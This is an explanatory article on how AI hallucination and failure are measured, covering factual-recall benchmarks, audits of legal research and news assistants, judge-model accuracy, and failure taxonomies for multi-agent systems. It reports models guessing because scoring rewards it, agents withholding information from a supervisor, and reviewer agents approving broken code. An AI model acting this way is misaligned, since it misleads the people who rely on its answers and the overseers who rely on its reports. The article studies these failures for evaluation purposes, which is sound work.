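The F-score still rewards guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if the answer is right, 2 to the top. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Half of GPT-4o's F-score is about 19 percent, so guesses that were wrong four times out of five would still raise its expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score has a loophole and suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

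### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around such a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

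The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then gives each reply one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three main measures are:

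accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above 0, so a program that always declined would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent of questions correctly but still scored higher than GPT-5 at high effort, which answered 39 percent correctly. Haiku's hallucination rate was 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.

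A model can also lead the index while making many errors. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the model took first place with a score of 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous accuracy leader. Those figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 53 percent of questions and wrong on about 40 percent.

### What the hallucination rate divides by

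A hallucination rate of 59 percent means that a model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it failed to get right. The rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so a model with this rate does not necessarily make up most of its answers.

Suppose two models, Bold and Cautious, each face 1,000 questions and give no partial answers. Bold answers 60 percent correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the rest. Cautious answers 30 percent correctly and gives wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest.

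| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 236 | 77 |
| Declined | 164 | 623 |
| Hallucination rate | 236/400 = 59% | 77/700 = 11% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 24% | 8% |
| Right answers, share of answers given | 72% | 80% |
| Index | 36 | 22 |

Bold's hallucination rate is more than five times Cautious's, but Bold gives only three times as many wrong answers. When Cautious answers, it is only somewhat more likely than Bold to be right.

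A researcher who checks every answer before using it would do better with Bold, which gives twice as many correct answers. A company that reads the answers out to customers might prefer Cautious if it has staff to take the questions the model declines. Without those staff, more than 60 percent of customers would get no answer. Cautious makes 159 fewer errors than Bold but refers 459 more questions to staff, or about 2.9 extra referrals for each error avoided. It is therefore cheaper if an error costs the company more than about 2.9 times as much as a referral.

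### Results from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026, and all the figures below come from the revised version. The words in brackets are the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The October results are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the November results from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude Fable 5.2 results from its live leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

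| Model (effort) | Date | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Undated | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November 17 | – | 59% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | November 17 | – | 55% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 28 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 28 | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
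| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 28 | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets so many more questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which would put it between 65 and 79 percent. With a hallucination rate of 59 percent, the model would answer 12 to 20 percent of all questions wrong.

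The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 300. Its rate is 40 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 200 of the 500 questions it didn't get right. After an update, it correctly answers 200 of the questions it used to decline. It still makes 200 errors, but there are now only 300 questions it doesn't get right, so its rate rises to 67 percent.

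A low rate is not evidence of knowledge either, because a model that knows almost nothing can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the live leaderboard, at 8 percent. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1 percent.

The effort setting and the choice of questions also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15 percent in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4 percent a month later on a revised set of questions, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. A difference between a September rate and a November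 one may therefore be due more to the questions than to the models.

Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2 percent and, within about three hours, 2 percent. Later that month, Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51 percent. Comparing these rates requires knowing what each was divided by.

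### Why scoring can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames much of the hallucination problem on how the field scores its tests. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues make a two-part argument, the first part of which explains why models make errors at all. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, and some of the facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Producing a true statement is in a sense harder than recognising one, and they prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling true statements from false ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

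The other part explains why later training does not teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. On a test that awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing is the best strategy, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. Training models to do well on such tests therefore rewards them for guessing.

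The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect:

q − (1 − q) × k

This is above 0 only if q/(1 − q) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester therefore sets:

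k = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with 80 percent confidence should answer, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. The expected score is 0 at 75 percent confidence and −0.6 at 60 percent. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, the penalty used in AA-Omniscience's index, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

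The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. At a penalty of 1, Bold beats Cautious by 36 points to 22. At a penalty of 3, Bold scores −11 and Cautious 7. The same happens with real models:

| Model (effort) | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | about 43 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 44 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | about 42 | about 29 |

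Claude Fable 5.2 leads clearly at a penalty of 1, the three models are nearly tied at 3, and Gemini 4 Argon leads at 9. These rankings are recalculated from rounded results, and they may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a 9-point penalty. AA-Omniscience's prompt gives no number, so a model that answers only when it is 90 percent sure follows the instructions but loses points on the index.

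### Objections and replies

One objection is that any penalty is arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues agree that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, but argue that stating the confidence threshold in the prompt makes the scoring fair even if the number is arbitrary, because a good model can adjust to any stated threshold. A model can do this only if its confidence is well calibrated. If it is 80 percent confident but right 60 percent of the time, it will answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points, and it will lose points on average. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested overstated its confidence.

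Kalai and colleagues also address the objection that researchers already have separate tests for hallucination. They answer that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want penalties for wrong answers in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests programming. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues more narrowly that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in tasks such as writing code. This narrower view is more convincing when a failed attempt is easy to detect, as when a programmer can run automatic tests on the code, than when nobody checks an agent's work.

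The paper concedes that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because they ignore hedged answers and treat a date that is one day out the same as one that is a century out. It argues that three categories are still better than two.

A harder problem for the theory is that developers face much the same leaderboards, yet their models' hallucination rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4 to 59 percent. The incentive to guess is real but can't be the whole explanation, and a developer can evidently train a model to guess less despite it.

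Some later tests have adopted parts of the proposal. AA-Omniscience cites the paper as a reason for its penalty. Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis has based 10 percent of its main model ranking on accuracy on that test and 5 percent on avoiding hallucination, so the penalty now affects a leaderboard that developers care about. The company also has an index that uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the paper, with an added option to decline.

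Other papers have kept the older scoring. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds SimpleQA as a cleaner set of 1,000 questions but still reports an F-score. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, uses the same set and score, and argues that the score makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

### Faulty answers and unusual questions

When a third trainer answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, about 3 percent of the questions turned out to have real faults, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. Haas and colleagues later listed wrong reference answers among their reasons for replacing the set.

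Such faults distort the hallucination rate more as models improve. Suppose 3 percent of AA-Omniscience's reference answers were wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly. The judge would mark those answers incorrect. Since 21 percent of the model's responses were not marked correct, these 3 percent would account for about 14 percentage points of its hallucination rate. Reference answers can also go out of date. AA-Omniscience asks about software and legislation, so a judge could mark an answer wrong because it reflected a later amendment.

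Scores also depend on the grading rules. AA-Omniscience instructs its judge to mark "1.5" as incorrect if the reference answer is version "1.5.0", though few programmers would call that a hallucination. It also tells the judge to count a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names. SimpleQA's judge marks a reply as incorrect if it adds a wrong name to the right one, even if the reply expresses uncertainty.

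The questions are also far more obscure than most questions people ask. Both sets favour questions that leading models got wrong, so their results can't serve as error rates for ordinary use. If a model correctly answered 98 percent of its users' questions and gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the rest, it would be wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. AA-Omniscience is in English only and relies heavily on American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording might suit OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote the questions. Memorised answers seem to be a smaller problem. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private questions in October 2026, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points.

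A good score on short factual questions is weak evidence that a model will get facts right in a longer answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both alone and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it and then get it wrong in an account of his life. Within a long answer, one error also made another more likely.

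Search tools change what these tests measure. SimpleQA's trainers had to link each answer to a supporting web page, so a chatbot with a search engine could look up many of the answers. Its score would then depend on how well it searches and reads. Abstention also becomes more useful, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can run a search instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have less knowledge but guess less often, may work well with search tools. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Even when the search finds the right page, the chatbot may misreport its contents.

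## Legal research tools and news assistants: checking answers against sources

Evaluators can score short fact questions against a list of correct answers. To find the other kind of hallucination, a statement that the given sources do not support, they have to read each cited source.

Answers to a single legal question can be true or false, and either supported or unsupported by their sources, in all four combinations. Suppose a lawyer asks what test American federal courts apply to abortion restrictions under the Constitution. Since the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision in 2022, the answer has been rational basis review, which most laws pass. Before that, it was the stricter undue burden test from the Casey decision.

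| | The cited case supports the answer | The cited case does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Rational basis review", citing Dobbs | "Rational basis review", citing Miranda, a case about police questioning |
| False answer | "Undue burden", citing Casey, which Dobbs overruled | "Undue burden", citing Miranda |

A false answer is hardest to catch when its source supports it, because a lawyer who follows the link will find what the answer describes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in which LexisNexis's research tool made this kind of error. The tool gave the undue burden test and cited a real case that had never been overturned but had relied on *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

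### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Legal publishers had advertised retrieval-augmented generation as a cure for hallucination. The software first searches a database for relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three products that work this way. They were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The companies have changed their products since, so the results are out of date, but the test method is still a good model.

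The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

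Coders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, while a partial answer without errors counted as correct. If an answer was correct, they then checked whether its citations supported its main claims. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. This covers every cell in the table above except the top left. Refusals and correct answers with no citation counted as incomplete, because neither asserts anything false.

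Three coders shared the work. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, relabelled a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4 percent of them. Two people who handed out the three labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 37 percent. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

kappa = (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77

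That is good agreement for legal questions, although with a sample of only 48, the 85.4 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% | 350 |
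| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about 50% | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate across all questions was nearly as low as that of Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. When the researchers counted only direct answers, however, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

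Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Westlaw's tool had made errors independently and at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26 percent of its answers would have contained at least one. Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between the two products. The rest came from worse misreadings. Some of the Westlaw tool's answers stated the opposite of what a court had held, and one stated that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

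### The dispute with the vendors

The first argument was about which product the researchers had tested. Thomson Reuters refused them access to AI-Assisted Research three times, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches articles by the company's own lawyers rather than cases and statutes, which explains many of its incomplete answers. The researchers pointed out that Thomson Reuters marketed those articles for general legal research, and that several law schools described the tool as part of Westlaw.

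After the first results came out, the company granted access to AI-Assisted Research, its main research tool. The researchers put the same questions to it in late May 2024 and added the results to a revised preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), dated June 3. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the company's tool they had tested earlier.

The vendors also used "hallucination" more narrowly than Magesh and colleagues did. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is defensible if it means only that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool could meet this standard by linking to Brown v. Board of Education in every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case by another judge. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to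 use the word only for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any plausible answer that was completely false.

Lawyers need to know whether a cited case supports the argument, and a working link alone doesn't show that. An American public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not stand for the principles attributed to them. A lawyer has to read the case to catch this error, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to search for a case and find that it was invented.

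*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes an even stricter test, which checks whether each authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings.

### Newer tests of legal tools

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises reading the Stanford study with caution in 2026 because it seems to concern older versions of the tools. A newer test of the same two companies' tools measures something different, but its results are not encouraging. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) examined features meant to compare the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from a survey that government lawyers compile by hand.

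Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions in the survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI mostly erred by missing provisions. It found 29 percent of them, and 69 percent of its "yes" answers were right. The score depends only on the yes or no, and a tool can lose marks by missing a law, so these figures are not hallucination rates.

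The scores may also be too low. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83 percent at first. The researchers then reviewed its apparent errors and found that many were real laws the government lawyers had missed, which raised its score to 92 percent. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, which had many more errors to review. Westlaw's input box also accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question.

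Other products have done better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT equalled or beat human lawyers on accuracy, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test had 200 questions on American law, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. As with New York's hiring audits, the published results may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

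Neither test repeats the Stanford design on the market leaders' current products, so neither measures how often their assistants now cite cases that do not support the answer. Court records document individual incidents but don't give a failure rate. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but the tracker does not count filings in which lawyers used AI without incident.

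*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested general chatbots by giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had a different name, so its rates exclude real cases that did not support the argument. The rate fell from around 25 percent for early models to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

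### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study of answers about the news. For the EBU's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and told the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

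The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated its accuracy, its sourcing, its separation of opinion from fact, any slant it added to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. An issue was "significant" if it materially affected the aspect being rated. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader. Of the answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least one issue, significant or not.

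Much of the headline figure comes from one assistant's handling of sources:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant problems on the general question about accuracy. It did worse on direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately. Without Gemini, the headline rate would have been about 34 percent. A sourcing problem could be a source that did not contain the claim or the lack of any link, which was especially common in Gemini's answers.

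That is one reason the 45 percent for news assistants and the 17 to 33 percent for legal tools don't show which kind of assistant is more reliable. The broadcasters counted a true answer without a citation as a significant issue, while the Stanford coders counted it only as incomplete. The broadcasters also counted missing context, which the Stanford coders did not treat as hallucination. A minor factual error, however, made a legal answer count as hallucinated but was not a significant issue in a news answer. The questions differed too, since many of the legal ones would be hard for a lawyer, while some of the news ones had a one-word answer.

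The judging also has weaknesses. Project teams checked every significant issue the journalists reported, which should have removed some false alarms, but the EBU doesn't describe a similar check of the answers the journalists passed. Its account of the method gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to give them more control over their material and are pressing regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevents judges from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still be biased about AI in general.

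The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of its own answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two tests. The assistants had probably improved, but the second set of questions may also have been easier. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so fewer were about stories that were still changing, which are difficult for assistants.

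The EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. A separate but related project by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact adds the repetition that the broadcasters' study lacked. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable. Recurring faults included giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

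### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Checking thousands of long answers by hand is slow, so researchers often automate this. A language model splits each answer into claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It overruled Casey in 2022" becomes "The Supreme Court overruled Casey in 2022". The software then finds evidence for each claim, and a judge model checks whether the evidence supports it.

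The choice of evidence determines which kind of hallucination the test detects. If the judge sees only the sources that the answer cited, the test measures whether those sources support the answer, and the undue burden answer that cites Casey will pass. If the software searches for the best evidence available, the test comes closer to measuring whether the answer is true, and the undue burden answer should fail.

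The hallucination rate also depends on whether the unit is a claim or an answer. If a single answer makes ten claims and the sources support eight of them, the rate is 20 percent by claim but 100 percent by answer, because the only answer counted contains an unsupported claim. Both figures are correct, so a company could advertise the first while its critics quote the second.

The rate by answer can change while the rate by claim stays the same. If 100 answers of ten claims each contain 200 unsupported claims in total, the rate by claim is 20 percent. The rate by answer is 100 percent if every answer contains two of them, but 20 percent if they are all in the same 20 answers. The two rates also differ for legal citations. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent per citation, a document with ten citations would have about a 49 percent chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors were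 independent.

The rate by claim is easier to manipulate. Padding an answer with obvious truths lowers it, and so does a splitter that divides the supported sentences more finely than the others. If the splitter had merged the eight supported claims into four, the rate would have been 2/6, or 33 percent. Neither rate measures omissions, which matter in summaries of testimony, so *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) points reviewers to missing facts as well as unsupported claims.

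### How accurate the judge models are

Magesh and colleagues rejected automatic scoring for their study because they thought experts needed to read the legal answers. Liu and colleagues have since measured how well models do a similar job. They took 1,000 excerpts from court briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of what a court had decided in a case, and checked these by hand. The set contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

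The best checker, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F-score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, was only 55.0 percent, so about 41 percent of its flags were right. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the agent found several of those. It caught 83.2 percent of the cases in which a citation misrepresented a decision, the category closest to checking whether a source supports a claim, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page references.

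Most of these figures show how well the agent finds planted errors, which is not the same as agreement with experts about the errors that models make unprompted. They also come from a set in which a quarter of the citations were faulty. False alarms do more damage when real errors are rarer. If r is the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then:

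reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 84 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 42 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, and so report a rate of 13.7 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. Yet it labels 897 claims correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 90 percent agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 95 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.41 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

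A tester who knows s and f can correct the rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.137 − 0.10) / (0.84 − 0.10) = 0.05

To estimate s and f, the tester needs experts to label a sample of claims from the system under test, including claims that the judge model passed. The experts will make mistakes too, so some of the judge model's apparent errors may be theirs. Stanford's coders disagreed on about 15 percent of the answers that two of them labelled, and the government lawyers' survey omitted real laws.

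## Multi-agent failure: labelling what went wrong in recorded runs

When a team of agents fails at a task, the final answer rarely shows why. Someone has to find the reason by closely reading the trace of the run, which may be thousands of lines long. Researchers have drawn up lists of failure types so that people and judge models can label traces in the same terms and count the results.

### The MAST taxonomy

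Many later studies start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts read about 150 traces without fixed categories. They described what went wrong in each, grouped similar problems, and kept reading until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. Sociologists developed this method, called grounded theory, to study interviews and field notes.

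Annotators then separately labelled the same small sets of traces. After each round they discussed their disagreements and split, merged or rewrote categories. Agreement eventually reached a kappa of 0.88, so people who had worked out the definitions together could apply them consistently. Someone with only the written definitions might apply them less consistently.

The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

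| Group | Share of all labels | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task's requirements (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Wrong checks (9%), missing or incomplete checks (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

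In an example from the design group, a user asked ChatDev, a team of programming agents, for a chess game that accepted moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the agents wrote one that required coordinates. In an example of misalignment, an agent handling a phone app learned that the login name had to be a phone number but did not tell its supervisor, and the login kept failing. In an example from the last group, ChatDev's reviewer agents approved a chess program because the code compiled, though it did not follow the rules of chess.

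Even in the misalignment group, the most common failure is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own actions, so a MAST label does not show that agents working together caused the failure.

### What the judge's agreement means

To label more traces than people could read, Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions of the failure modes and some worked examples to a judge model, OpenAI's o1. It agreed with people on 94 percent of decisions about whether a trace contained a given mode, with a kappa of 0.77. It then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

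An overall figure can hide poor performance on rare modes. Suppose a person and a judge model check 100 traces for two modes and agree on 94 traces each time:

| | Repeated steps | Withheld information |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 37 | 4 |
| Only the person marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the judge marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 57 | 90 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 87% |
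| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.54 |

For repeated steps, the person and the judge each mark 40 percent of the traces, so chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.42/0.48 = 0.88. For withheld information, the judge finds only four of the seven cases the person found. That mode made up less than 1 percent of MAST's labels, so a judge could do badly on it with hardly any effect on the overall kappa.

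### Which agent, and at which step

A developer who knows that a team of agents checked its work badly still has to find out which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for this problem. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems to suit particular questions, and people designed the other, Magentic-One.

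The researchers define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts looked for it in each log, sometimes visiting the same websites as the agents to see what information had been available. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, so the final labels do not show how often people working separately would have chosen the same step.

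The definition describes an experiment, but the experts had to judge its outcome from the log. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step. A strict reading could therefore identify a harmless early slip as the cause of the failure, because the imagined correction would also remove the later mistake that ruined the task.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting GPT-4o to find the decisive error. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer in the prompt:

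| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures are 53.5 percent for finding the agent and 14.2 percent for finding the step, but no single method achieved both. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent but was worse than random guessing at finding the step. Random guessing did fairly well on steps because logs from the program-built systems had at most ten. Magentic-One's logs had up to 130 steps, and none of the three methods found the exact step in more than 9 percent of them. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, reading the whole log succeeded 43 percent of the time.

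The methods were more useful when their results were totalled across runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often to blame, so a developer would know where to start.

These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still cites them to argue that a complete trace does not establish why a run failed, since it may support several explanations. For example, a coordinator might give a vague instruction and a search agent might guess what it means. A clearer instruction or a question from the search agent might have prevented the failure, so two careful readers could reasonably blame different agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts this ambiguity and provides 289 failures that experts labelled from several perspectives.

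### How many traces a taxonomy needs

A failure mode that does not appear in 150 independent traces could still occur in up to 2 percent of runs, by the 3/n rule. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection of 3,211 failed debates. Several agents in each debate answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, usually for up to five rounds. The researchers used language models to sort the failures into six broad categories and 26 fine labels.

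They then drew random samples to see how much of the taxonomy each contained. Fifty traces included every broad category but only 81 percent of the fine labels. It took 500 traces to reach 95 percent and 2,000 to reach 99 percent. One of the rarest labels, for a misread tool result, applied to 14 of the 3,211 traces, so a sample of 50 would have about a 20 percent chance of including it.

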